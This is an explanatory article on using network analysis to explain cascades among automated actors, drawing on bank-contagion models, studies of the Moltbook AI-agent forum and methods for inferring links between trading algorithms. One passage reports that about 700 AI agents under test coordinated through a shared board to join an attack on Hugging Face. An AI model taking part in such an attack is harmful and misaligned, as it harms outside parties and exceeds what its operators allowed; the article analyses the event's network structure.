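# Explaining cascades among automated actors by network analysis

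## What a cascade is and what a network can explain about it

A cascade is a sequence of failures or changes of behaviour in which earlier ones help to cause later ones. Cascades occur in power grids, banking systems and food webs. They also occur among automated actors, which are programs that act without human approval of each step, such as trading algorithms, software services and AI agents. Network analysis explains a cascade by mapping which actors affect which others and working out how far a failure would spread among them. Most of its tools come from the study of how one bank's failure brings down others.

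### A wrong price and four programs

Suppose a wholesaler's pricing program publishes a price of €1.20 per metre for a cable that should cost €12. Three other programs act on this price within a minute. A shop's repricing program cuts the retail price, an AI purchasing agent orders forty kilometres of cable, and an accounting program marks down the stock in the warehouse. The accounting program also reads the purchasing agent's orders, and the wholesaler's program reads the shop's retail price before it computes its next price.

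Each program is a node. A link is a route by which one node affects another, and it has a direction. For example, the pricing program affects the purchasing agent, but not the reverse. A link can also have a weight, which here is the share of an error that gets through. With a weight of 0.8, a 10 percent error in the published price causes an 8 percent error in the shop's price. The weights for every pair of nodes form the matrix of links.

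| Effect of row on column | Pricing | Repricing | Purchasing | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repricing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Purchasing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Accounting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node with far more links than most. The pricing program is the hub of this small network, with three outgoing links and one incoming link. A path is a chain of links, and the product of their weights is the share of an error that the path carries. The path from pricing through purchasing to accounting carries 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the original error, in addition to the 0.5 that reaches accounting directly. A loop is a path that returns to its start. In the loop between pricing and repricing, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent, of an error remains after each round trip.

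The spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix, summarizes such loops in one number. In a linear model, small disturbances die out when it is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1. In the example it is √0.4, or about 0.63. If the pricing program gave the shop's price three times as much weight, the product of the weights around the loop would be 1.2 and the spectral radius would be about 1.10. Every round trip would enlarge the error by a fifth until a limit or a person stopped it. Without the loop, the spectral radius would be zero, but the purchasing agent would still have bought the cable, so the spectral radius is not a reliable measure of damage.

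Ecologists found the same condition in the 1970s. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) describes May's finding that a large random assembly of species, each stable on its own, abruptly becomes unstable once mα² exceeds 1, where m is the average number of links per species and α is the average strength of those links. The spectral radius of the random matrix of links is about α√m, so the two tests agree.

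A network's topology is the arrangement of its links, regardless of what the nodes are. In the random graph of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, every possible link exists with the same probability p. With N nodes, the average degree, or number of links per node, is p(N − 1), and most nodes have a degree close to that average. Among 1,001 programs with p = 0.01, for example, the average is 10, and a program with 40 links almost never occurs. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a model in which nodes join one at a time and are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. A few early nodes then become hubs, while most nodes have only a few links.

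Many real networks have such hubs. Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, lists the internet, food webs and some payment systems in his speech *Rethinking the financial network* (2009). A random failure in such a network will probably hit a minor node and go no further, whereas the failure of a hub can stop the whole system. The network is robust yet fragile, in that most shocks die out but a rare one spreads almost everywhere. So a long quiet period is poor evidence of safety, because it may only mean that no hub has yet come under stress.

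### Contagion, shared medium and common cause

The cable case is an example of contagion along links. Each program went wrong because of something it received from another program that had already gone wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical for AI agents. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a bar chart as 105 thousand, a procurement agent orders material for the larger number, a planning agent reorganises the factory around it, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

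Actors can also affect one another without any direct link, through a shared medium that all of them read and change. A market price is the standard example. When one algorithm sells, the price falls, and other algorithms that have never exchanged a message with it sell too. In Haldane and May's banking model, contagion through loans weakens at each round by a factor of roughly the number of creditors, because a defaulting bank's creditors divide the loss among them. Losses through asset prices instead get stronger, because the discount on an asset grows with the number of failing banks that hold it.

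When actors fail from a common cause, nothing passes between them. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents that are all variants of one language model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model misclassifies, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Haldane and May write that booms and busts in the wider economy have historically been the largest single source of trouble in banking.

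Their arithmetic on diversification shows how actors can create a common cause of failure while each tries to protect itself. In their example, there are N banks and N unrelated assets, and each asset has a small probability ε of a collapse that would ruin a bank holding nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, each bank fails with probability ε and all of them fail with probability ε^N. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, the banks can only fail together, which happens with probability N^N ε^N / N!. For five banks and ε = 0.01, diversifying cuts each bank's risk from one in a hundred to about 2.6 in a billion, but makes total collapse 26 times as likely.

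These mechanisms can be hard to tell apart in a log file, because each can show up as several actors failing in quick succession. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, illustrates the problem with two students, Cam and Sam, who both move to a neighbourhood where fast food restaurants replace the gym and the grocery store. Cam gains weight at once and Sam some months later, so it looks as if Cam influenced Sam. Similarly, two services might load the same faulty date library, with one running its job at 9:00 and the other at 9:05. The crash appears to spread from the first service to the second, but the library caused both failures.

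Similarity between linked actors can also be mistaken for contagion. Programs from one vendor are more likely to exchange data and also more likely to share a weakness. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that the two effects cannot in general be separated using observational data without strong assumptions. Comparing the strength of the association in the two directions of a link does not solve the problem, because similarity, like contagion, can be asymmetric.

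Ogburn defines a contagion effect as a comparison between what would happen to an actor at time t if its neighbour had been in one state just before and what would happen if the neighbour had been in another. When an actor has several neighbours, the comparison must fix the states of all of them. This remains a thought experiment when the actors are students, but when they are programs an engineer can often run it, by replaying the morning with a price of €12 and checking whether the purchasing agent still orders forty kilometres of cable. Records of software versions also list many of the components the programs share. An analyst of automated actors is therefore better placed than a sociologist, at least inside one organisation.

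Dependence among actors also reduces the amount of evidence they provide. For 1,000 programs with a pairwise correlation of only 0.01, Ogburn's formula gives an effective sample size of about 91 independent observations.

Identifying the mechanism matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Checking incoming data, cutting a link or dividing the network into modules will slow contagion, but none of these stops a fall in a shared price. In that case it helps more if actors can avoid selling in a hurry, and Haldane and May recommend larger holdings of liquid assets for this purpose. The remedy for a shared flaw is diversity, such as different base models for the five fraud detectors. But diversity would not have protected the wholesaler's customers, since five purchasing agents with different models could all have acted on the same wrong price.

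### Why the tools come from finance

Banks suit this kind of analysis unusually well because they lend to one another, keep accounts of what they lend and fail in a legally defined way. In *Financial Contagion*, Allen and Gale (2000) set out an early model that researchers still use as a reference point. It has four identical regions, A to D, each with its own banks. Some depositors need their money early, and others can wait. The banks keep part of the deposits in cash and put the rest into long-term investments that pay well at maturity but badly if sold early. Because one region tends to need cash when another has it to spare, banks insure themselves by holding deposits with one another.

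This works as long as there is enough cash in total. Allen and Gale then add an event that nobody had planned for: region A needs slightly more cash than usual and no other region has a surplus. To avoid selling investments at a loss, every bank withdraws its deposits from the others. These withdrawals cancel out and leave A to cope alone. A's banks fail if the shortage exceeds their buffer, which is the cash they can raise by early sales while keeping enough for the patient depositors not to run. Any bank with deposits in A then takes a loss, and it fails too if

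z(c₁ − q) > b,

where z is the deposit it holds in A, c₁ the promised payment per unit, q what A can actually pay, and b the bank's own buffer.

Allen and Gale work in symbols, so the numbers here are an illustration chosen to meet their conditions. Each region has deposits of 1, half in cash and half in an investment that returns 1.2 times the outlay at maturity and 0.4 times if sold early. Depositors have logarithmic utility. Normally half of them withdraw early, taking 1 per unit deposited. In this example, 56 percent of depositors in region A do so.

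| Pattern of claims | Deposit in each counterpart | Loss when A fails | Buffer | Regions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: each region holds deposits in one neighbour | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.033 | A, B, C, D |
| Complete: each holds deposits in all others | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.033 | A |
| Two separate pairs | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.033 | A, B |

In the ring, A holds deposits in B, B in C, C in D and D in A. Failure spreads in the opposite direction, from A to D to C to B, because a creditor loses money when its debtor collapses. The complete network contains more lending than the ring (0.3 per region against 0.2), but only A fails, because A's three creditors each take a loss small enough to survive. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) presents the result as a trade-off between risk sharing and possible contagion.

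The regions are identical and the shock is the same each time, so the pattern of claims alone accounts for the different outcomes. But the pattern makes a difference only for some buffer sizes. If the investment returned 1.5 at maturity, the buffer would rise to 0.067, more than the loss of 0.050, and even a shock large enough to make A fail would stop there in either network. If the buffer were below 0.023, the complete network would collapse just as the ring does. Allen and Gale add that banks choose their claims and may settle on a pattern that carries contagion even when every link is available to them.

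The 2008 financial crisis brought this work from theory into policy. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Haldane reports that market participants believed Lehman was party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. Net payouts on its contracts came to only around $5 billion. The wider damage came from banks hoarding cash because they were afraid to lend to others that might be exposed to losses. Someone using only a map of the swap contracts would have predicted a much smaller event.

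Regulators had long worried about banks "too big to fail". By April 2009, *Prevent Institutions Becoming Too Connected to Fail* (Espinosa-Vega, 2009) was presenting International Monetary Fund research on institutions whose links made their collapse intolerable. The IMF's *Press Points for Chapter 2* (2009) warned that these links went beyond loans between banks, since one institution's trouble in renewing its debts had spilled over to the whole system. Haldane and May concluded that a bank's required capital should reflect the harm its failure would do to the system, whereas the usual rules were based on the bank's own chance of failing. Measures of that harm include DebtRank, which passes partial distress along weighted links.

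### What carries over to algorithms

Nodes, weights, paths and eigenvalues apply to software unchanged. In Haldane and May's model, a bank is solvent while its loans to other banks and its outside assets exceed its deposits and borrowing, and the difference is the loss it can absorb. But a pricing program has no balance sheet, so the analyst must define both its loss and its capacity to absorb one. Loss might mean money, minutes of downtime or the number of wrong orders. Capacity might be a rule that rejects any price more than 20 percent away from yesterday's, or a backup source. Different definitions can produce different cascades in the same network.

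Information also spreads differently from debt. A bank's creditors divide its loss among them, but three readers of a wrong price each receive the whole error. The protective effect of dense links in Allen and Gale's model therefore does not automatically apply to information. It does apply if each program averages many independent sources, so that each source has little weight. Reid and colleagues think AI agents are especially exposed to such errors, because they typically accept a flawed input that a human colleague might question. A program may also fail without stopping, as the wholesaler's did when it went on publishing prices.

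Data on the network are also hard to get. A bank regulator can demand a list of exposures, but the links between programs often cross company boundaries, and in many cases nobody will have a complete record of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn of failures between agents of different organisations that fall outside any single organisation's controls.

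### When the pattern of links would be enough

The link pattern alone determines the outcome of a cascade only if three conditions hold. First, the map must contain every route by which actors affect one another, including any shared price or shared flaw. Second, the actors must be alike in how they respond and how much they can absorb, or differ too little to matter. Third, the links and the actors' behaviour must stay fixed while the cascade runs, so no actor drops a supplier or changes its rules. Allen and Gale assume most of this. For real programs, each condition is an empirical claim, and where one fails the analyst needs to know more than the link pattern.

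The analyst first decides what counts as an actor and a link, and estimates the links that no record shows. The analyst then chooses a contagion rule, often a threshold model, in which a node fails once enough of its neighbours have failed, and ranks the actors by how much damage each one's failure would do. Shared media, common causes and the order of events need separate treatment. Order matters because a failure can only spread along contacts that happen in the right sequence. The analyst next compares the data with randomised versions to see how much the links predict, and checks whether actors changed their links or behaviour along the way. The analyst can also look for signs that would have given warning. Finally, the analyst reconstructs a real cascade and tests whether removing the supposed cause would have prevented it.

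## Deciding what counts as an actor and a link

To turn a log of messages, calls or trades into a network, the analyst has to choose what counts as a node and a link, which way each link points, how much it weighs and how long a period the network covers. Several researchers drew the network of Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, within weeks of its launch in January 2026, and their results show how much these choices matter. Much as on Reddit, accounts write posts in topic-based communities, comment on posts, reply to comments and give upvotes. Under the rules, only agents may post, while humans watch.

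### Two networks from one set of data

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) builds two networks from the same twelve days of data. In one, two accounts are linked if both posted in the same community. In the other, a link runs from each commenter to the author of the post they commented on.

| | Posted in the same community | Commented on a post |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,191 | 14,067 |
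| Links | 31,995,740 | 109,032 |
| Share of possible links present | 62% | 0.055% |
| Average number of steps between accounts | 1.36 | 3.16 |
| Global clustering | 0.991 | 0.026 |

Global clustering is the share of cases in which two links that meet at a node have a third link closing the triangle. Its value here, 0.991, follows from how the network defines a link. Everyone who posts in a community is linked to everyone else who posts there, and most accounts posted in one large general community. A single community with 8,000 posters produces 32 million pairs, about as many as the whole network contains. Two accounts in it may never have read each other's posts, so the high value does not suggest, as it normally would, a very close-knit group through which a failure could spread in one or two steps. The comment network is the better guide to who reacted to whom.

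### Accounts, programs, models and owners

A node should be whatever fails or changes as one unit, and that unit depends on the failure under study. Suppose the cable shop runs three copies of its repricing program on one AI model. If one copy crashes, the other two carry on, so each copy should be a node. If the model's supplier releases a faulty update, all three copies fail from a common cause, so the model is the better node. If the shop stops paying its wholesaler, the whole firm loses access, so the firm should be the node.

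The Moltbook studies use accounts as nodes because accounts are what the platform shows. But Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found an unsecured database showing about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. The exposed system also let people post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32 percent of those in Li's main sample. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were a median of 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although their texts were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could point to several operators. If Li is right, four of the busiest nodes are a single actor, and a fault in one script would stop all four from posting.

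Li also tried to estimate how many accounts humans steered. Many agents run on OpenClaw, a software framework that wakes them at regular intervals, which are at least four hours for Moltbook. Li therefore expected independent agents to post regularly, and measured each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the time between posts divided by the mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8 percent as human-influenced (above 1.0), and the other 29.9 percent as unclear.

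These percentages are weak evidence. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts a random half of the time has a coefficient of about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group even though no human is involved. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for five days, apart from one 44-hour gap, has a coefficient of 1.34 if the gap is included. Moltbook had an outage, which Li puts at 44 hours and uses to validate the method, because most accounts that posted soon after the restart had irregular timing. But Li dates the restart to 3 February, and Price and colleagues counted 41,518 comments on 2 February, the busiest day in their data.

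The ownership figures are firmer, and enough to limit what the network can show. Humans also write the agents' prompts and goals, which is why Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, call the platform a hybrid human–AI system. A hub on Moltbook may be an agent that other agents seek out, or a person with a script. Apparent contagion is ambiguous in the same way, because if one owner posts a slogan from fifty accounts, the log looks as if the slogan had spread among fifty agents. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1 percent of messages in the first three and a half days were exact duplicates.

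### What one comment counts for

Reciprocity is the share of links that have a link in the opposite direction. It matters for cascades because a pair of mutual links forms a loop. Estimates of reciprocity on Moltbook differ by a factor of about twenty. Price and colleagues counted only comments on posts as links, and so did Li. Holtz also counted replies to comments, as did Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2026) in *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook*.

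| Study | Period (2026) | What makes a link | Accounts | Links | Reciprocity | Global clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 Jan–8 Feb | Comment on a post | 14,067 | 109,032 | 0.95% | 0.026 |
| Li | 27 Jan–10 Feb | Comment on a post | 22,620 | 68,207 | 1.09% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 27 Jan–10 Feb | Comment or reply | 39,557 | 697,688 | 13.6% | 0.0084 |
| Holtz | 27–31 Jan | Comment or reply | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% | 0.043 |

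Replies probably explain much of the gap. When an author answers a commenter under its own post, the answer creates a link back to the commenter only if replies count as links. Zhu and colleagues' figures imply about 47,000 mutual pairs. Their data contain 139,981 replies to comments, enough to account for all of those pairs.

Missing data could also explain a large part of it. If a crawl catches each link independently with probability s, it catches both links of a mutual pair with probability s², so a true reciprocity of r appears as rs. Li had only 11.6 percent of all comments. At that rate, a true reciprocity of 13.6 percent would appear as 1.6 percent. Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post. They found 20,040 posts, while Zhu and colleagues found 420,259 over a period three days longer. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting both kinds of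 link in one complete crawl.

The difference affects the comparison with humans. Li compares the figure of 1.09 percent with the 20 to 30 percent typical of human social networks and concludes that agents reciprocate 23 times less. Zhu and colleagues applied the same rule to Moltbook and Reddit and found reciprocity of 13.6 percent on Moltbook and 31.0 percent on Reddit, a factor of 2.3. Their comparison is much fairer, though they had only one week of Reddit data.

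Clustering depends on the formula as well as on the links. Zhu and colleagues report a global clustering of 0.0084 for Moltbook but an average local clustering of 0.330. Local clustering is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other, and the average weights every node equally. Global clustering pools the pairs from all nodes, so nodes with many neighbours count for more. The two can differ widely in a network of two linked hubs and 1,000 small nodes, each linked only to both hubs. The local average is 0.998, because each small node's two neighbours are linked. The global figure is 0.003, because nearly all the pairs are pairs of small nodes that share a hub but have no link between them. An analyst who saw only the local figure might expect many alternative routes between small nodes, but every route runs through a hub.

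The measured concentration of attention also depends on what the analyst counts. Hou and Ji found that the top 10 percent of accounts received nearly half of all comments and replies. Price and colleagues found that the top 1 percent received 97.0 percent of upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all accounts have equal amounts and close to 1 when one account has everything, was 0.992 for upvotes received but only 0.601 for posts written. However, upvotes are a doubtful measure of agents' attention. One post had 886,840 upvotes, while the crawl found only 15,083 accounts that had ever posted or commented. Most of those votes must have come from accounts that wrote nothing or from repeated voting, and the platform does not reveal who voted.

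### Direction, weight and time

A comment link points from the commenter to the author, but influence mostly runs the other way, because the commenter is reacting to the post. An analyst tracing a cascade therefore has to reverse the arrows, because their direction affects which accounts look dangerous. Price and colleagues ranked accounts by how actively they commented on popular authors and by how many comments they drew from active commenters, and the two top-twenty lists have no account in common. Even the reversed arrows miss some influence, since an agent can act on a post without commenting, and an author can change its behaviour after reading the comments.

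The easiest way to weight a link is to count the messages sent along it. This works badly when one message can do more harm than a thousand others, as the wholesaler's single wrong price did. Message counts also make the spectral radius meaningless as a test. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies the spectral radius by ten, so comparing it with 1 makes sense only if each weight is the share of an error that passes through the link. For shared communities, Price and colleagues reduced the weight of large groups by letting a community with k posters add 1/(k − 1) to the weight of each pair. Two accounts that share a community of five get 0.25, and two that share one of 5,000 get 0.0002. This is a sensible correction for group size, but it does not measure how much one account affects another.

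The choice of time window can create hubs or remove them. Of the timestamped comments from the four busiest accounts in Li's data, 99.8 percent date from 5 February. A network that ends on 4 February hardly contains these hubs, while one that covers the whole fortnight makes them look permanent. Short windows also cut off slow replies. In the daily networks of Price and colleagues, median reciprocity was about 0.5 percent, roughly half the value for the whole period. But a long window connects accounts that were never active together. The median time between an account's first and last action was 2.48 minutes, so many paths in the twelve-day network join accounts that had stopped before others began. For a cascade, the window should be about as long as the time in which one failure can cause another. Where links change quickly, a single fixed network may not be usable.

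### Agents linked to a board or to one another

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to one shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

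The analyst can draw this record with the board as a node, which gives 1,200 links, one per agent, and makes the board the only hub. If the analyst instead leaves the board out and links every pair of agents that used it, the network has 719,400 links and no hub, because every agent has the same degree. In a third network, links run only from agents that assigned work to the agents that received it, and particular agents stand out. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that came from it directly or through others. Its importance also depends on the time window, since its share was closer to 20 percent on 9 July and about 5 percent by 11 July. These estimates are rough because they rely on an AI model to classify the messages.

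Which network to use depends on the question. An analyst studying what would have happened without the board, which is a shared medium, needs the network that includes it. The network of assignments is the one to use for studying whether the group could have organised itself without its main coordinator. Neither network proves that removing the board or the coordinator would have worked, because the agents might have found a replacement.

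### When software pairs the traders

A financial exchange records exactly who traded with whom, when and for how much, which makes trades easy to use as links. On an anonymous electronic exchange, however, a trade need not reflect any relationship between the buyer and the seller. Matching software pairs each incoming order with waiting orders at the best available price, so the buyer does not choose the seller and may never learn who it was.

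In *Are Networks Priced?*, Cohen-Cole, Kirilenko and Patacchini (2010) treated trades as links between traders. They studied the electronic markets for Dow and S&P 500 e-mini futures, which are contracts on American share indexes, and claimed that network spillovers explain as much as 90 percent of the variation in individual traders' returns. They also estimated that a $1 gain for one trader leads on average to $20 in gains for all traders.

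A common way to model such spillovers is to write each trader's return as

rᵢ = φ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ + uᵢ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of counterparty j in trader i's network, φ is the strength of the spillover and uᵢ is everything else that affects the return. If each trader's weights add up to 1, a shock of 1 to a single trader has an average total effect of 1/(1 − φ). A multiplier of 20 then requires φ = 0.95, meaning that 95 percent of the average change in counterparties' returns would pass to the trader at each step.

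This correlation is unlikely to be causal. Suppose programs A and B each buy one contract at the same price in the same second, A from C and B from D. If the software had paired A with D and B with C instead, the network would have different links, but every program would hold the same contracts at the same price and make the same profit. So the pairing cannot have affected anyone's return. More likely, programs with similar strategies trade at the same moments, so they often meet each other and also face the same price movements. Shalizi and Thomas described this confusion of similarity with contagion.

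In a futures market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so gains and losses add up to zero before fees, and an extra dollar for one trader cannot add $20 to the total. Cohen-Cole and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a large reallocation of returns among traders. This is possible, but under that interpretation the multiplier does not measure how much a shock damages the market as a whole.

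Trade networks can still be useful despite this objection. The journal version of the study, *Trading networks and liquidity provision* (Cohen-Cole, Kirilenko and Patacchini, 2014), makes a more modest claim in its abstract, which omits the 90 percent figure and offers the model as a possible shorthand for the consequences of a mistyped order or a withdrawal of liquidity. Adamic, Brunetti and colleagues (2017) examined more than 12,000 networks of traders in the S&P 500 contract and found that changes in the network came before changes in trading volume and in measures of liquidity. Network variables and returns also helped to predict each other's later values. These findings suggest that the pattern of trades is a useful sign of the state of the market, which could be true even if no trader affects its counterparties.

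Evidence of relationships would be stronger if some pairs traded with each other much more often than their timing and strategies would predict. Some stock markets have such pairs, and their preferences can last for months. Without such pairs, the analyst should not treat a trade on an anonymous exchange as a route for contagion. One program's orders can still harm the others by moving the price or using up the available offers, so a network that links each program to the market represents the mechanism better than a record of who traded with whom.

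## Inferring links between trading algorithms from time series

Brokers and exchanges can often see when each client's program bought or sold, but not what it was reacting to. An analyst who has only these time series must infer the links from the timing of the trades. Four common methods are statistically validated networks, Granger causality and the related transfer entropy, the kinetic Ising model, and Hawkes processes. Each can detect that the activity of two programs is related. One program may be affecting the other, or both may be reacting to the same news or running the same code.

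### Counting joint activity

Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, introduced a test that links two actors only if they coincide more often than chance would explain. To apply it to trading, the analyst cuts the record into T intervals of equal length and notes the intervals in which each program traded. Suppose program A is active in a intervals and program B in b. If B's intervals were a random draw from all T, the probability of exactly X joint intervals would follow the hypergeometric distribution,

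H(X) = C(a, X) · C(T − a, b − X) / C(T, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value is the sum of H(X) from the observed number of joint intervals upwards.

For example, if program A is active in 100 of 1,000 intervals and program B in 80, chance alone would make both active in 100 × 80 / 1,000 = 8 intervals on average. If both are active in 20, the p-value is 0.000039. That would be strong evidence of a relationship if the analyst had looked at only these two programs.

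But 500 programs form 124,750 pairs. If every pair had these activity levels, about five would reach 20 joint intervals by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. At the 1 percent level, the limit becomes 0.01 / 124,750, or about 8 in 100 million. The pair's p-value is nearly 500 times too large, and the pair would need 25 joint intervals to pass. More data would also help. With the same rates over 2,000 intervals, the pair would have 40 joint intervals and a p-value of about 7 in a billion, which is low enough to pass.

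The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false link in the whole network below 1 percent, but, as *Core of communities in bipartite networks* (2017) notes, it usually misses many real links. The false-discovery correction is looser and limits the expected share of false links among those the analyst accepts. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with k × 0.01 / 124,750, and accepts every pair up to the largest k that passes. A and B would pass if at least 484 pairs had p-values as small as theirs. Luck would account for about five of these, or 1 percent. Whether the analyst accepts a link depends on how many other pairs look related. The two corrections can produce very different networks. Among 500 US stocks, Tumminello and colleagues found 2,230 links with Bonferroni and 11,281 with the false-discovery correction.

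The length of the intervals should suit the speed of the reactions, as with the time windows for Moltbook. A boundary between intervals can also separate two trades that are a millisecond apart. *Co-trading networks for modeling dynamic interdependency structures and estimating high-dimensional covariances* (Lu, Reinert and Cucuringu, 2024) avoids this boundary problem in a network of stocks by counting the trades that fall within a set time before or after each trade.

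### High-frequency traders and their partners

*High-frequency trading and networked markets* (Musciotto, Piilo and Mantegna, 2021) applies the hypergeometric formula to records that show both sides of each trade. It covers the 20 most liquid stocks on the London Stock Exchange in 2004–2006 and on Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange in 2010–2011 and 2018. The nodes are the exchanges' member firms, which trade for themselves or for clients. The formula is applied to counts of trades instead of intervals. For each stock and month, T is the number of trades, a is the number in which firm A accepted a waiting offer, and b is the number in which firm B had placed the waiting offer. Pairs in the upper tail of the distribution trade with each other unusually often, and pairs in the lower tail unusually rarely.

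High-frequency traders in Stockholm traded with slower firms more often, and with one another less often, than random pairing would produce. Tests rejected random pairing for every stock and every month of 2011 and 2018.

The preferences also lasted longer in the later data. Links are easier to detect when there are more trades, so Musciotto and colleagues compared three stocks that each had about 100,000 trades a month. In London in 2006, only 4 directed pairs traded unusually often in six or more months of the year. In Stockholm there were 70 such pairs in 2011 and 104 in 2018. The increase from 4 to 70 coincides with a change of exchange, so high-frequency trading need not explain all of it, but the increase from 70 to 104 took place within one exchange.

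Musciotto and colleagues attribute the avoidance to strategy, even though the waiting offers were anonymous. But their test assumes that any trade in the month could have paired any two firms. If fast firms accept offers mainly when other fast firms have withdrawn theirs, they will seem to avoid one another even though none of them knows who is on the other side. The patterns are clearly stable, but that does not mean trouble at one firm would spread to its frequent partners.

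### Groups of traders that act in step

Where the counterparties are unknown, the same test can sort traders into groups. Challet, Chicheportiche and colleagues (2016) did this in *Statistically validated lead-lag networks and inventory prediction in the foreign exchange market* for currency clients of a large bank and of Swissquote, a Swiss online broker. For each hour, they classified each of the 500 most active clients as a net buyer, a net seller or neutral. They linked clients whose states coincided more often than chance would explain, using a false-discovery rate of 5 percent, and divided the network into groups with a clustering algorithm. They then compared each group's state in one hour with every group's state in the next to find out which groups moved first.

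The groups were stable. Successive groupings scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on average, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. Most links from one hour to the next ran from a group to itself, but some ran between groups. In one case, a group regularly sold euros for dollars in the hour after another group did. A machine-learning model that used the groups' states predicted the direction of the next hour's net orders from Swissquote's clients in data it had not seen. It failed for the bank's clients, who may trade on a different timescale.

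Challet and colleagues think that clients act at the same time because they use the same strategies, the same sources of information, or both. One group may lead another simply because its strategy reacts faster, as when two programs follow moving averages of different lengths. The groups are therefore more useful for identifying programs that may fail for the same reason than for tracing how failures spread from one program to another.

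### Predicting one program from another

Granger causality is a test of whether A's past activity improves a prediction of B that already uses B's own past. With x for A's activity and y for B's, the analyst fits

yₜ = c + Σₖ φₖ yₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ γₖ xₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

twice, first with every γ set to zero and then with the γs free. A "Granger-causes" B if the prediction errors e are significantly smaller in the second fit. The method needs many more observations than coefficients, and the relationship must stay the same throughout the record.

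Including B's own past trades prevents the common mistake of inferring a link from A to B from correlation alone. Suppose A and B always buy together and sell together, and each tends to continue in the same direction for several minutes. A's trades then correlate with B's next trades, but they don't help predict them once B's own earlier trades are known.

The length of the time step matters just as much here. In *Emergence of statistically validated financial intraday lead-lag relationships* (2014), Curme, Tumminello and colleagues measured the correlation between one stock's return and another's return in the next period, for 100 large US companies. Counting each stock paired with itself, there are 10,000 ordered pairs, so the Bonferroni limit at the 1 percent level is one in a million. They shuffled the order of the periods a million times and kept a link only if no shuffle gave an equally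 strong correlation. In data from 2011–2012, they found one link with periods of 130 minutes, two with 65 minutes, and many more below 30 minutes, partly because shorter periods provide more data to test. But if one program reacts to another within a second, both actions fall into the same five-minute period and the analyst cannot tell which came first.

Transfer entropy extends the idea to relationships that are not linear. It is the amount of information that A's current state x adds about B's next state y′ when B's current state y is already known:

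T(A→B) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ],

summed over all combinations of states. If A buys or sells at random and B copies A's last action, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from A to B and 0 from B to A. The price of this generality is a greater need for data. With two possible states and one past step for each program, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities of 8 combinations. With five past steps each, there are 2,048. Estimates from short records also tend to be above zero for unrelated programs, so the analyst needs shuffled data for comparison.

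Testing one pair at a time can produce false links and miss real ones. If A affects B and B affects C, the test may find a link from A to C that disappears once the regression includes B's activity. Suppose instead that A and B each choose at random whether to buy or sell, and C buys if they chose the same and sells if they differed. A and B together determine what C does, but neither alone helps predict it, so pairwise tests miss both links.

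### Filling in the views of inactive traders

The kinetic Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, describes all traders together. Each trader i has a view yᵢ, which is +1 if the trader expects the price to rise and −1 if the trader expects it to fall. The probability of a positive view in the next period is

P(yᵢ(t+1) = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2gᵢ(t))), with gᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ yⱼ(t) + hᵢ + bᵢ r(t).

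Here Jᵢⱼ is the influence of trader j on trader i, hᵢ is i's general tendency to buy, and bᵢ is i's reaction to the latest price return r(t). If Jᵢⱼ is 0.5 and the other terms are zero, i buys with a probability of 73 percent after j has bought and 27 percent after j has sold. The matrix J is the network. Because the influences add up, this model would also miss the case where C reacts to whether A and B agree.

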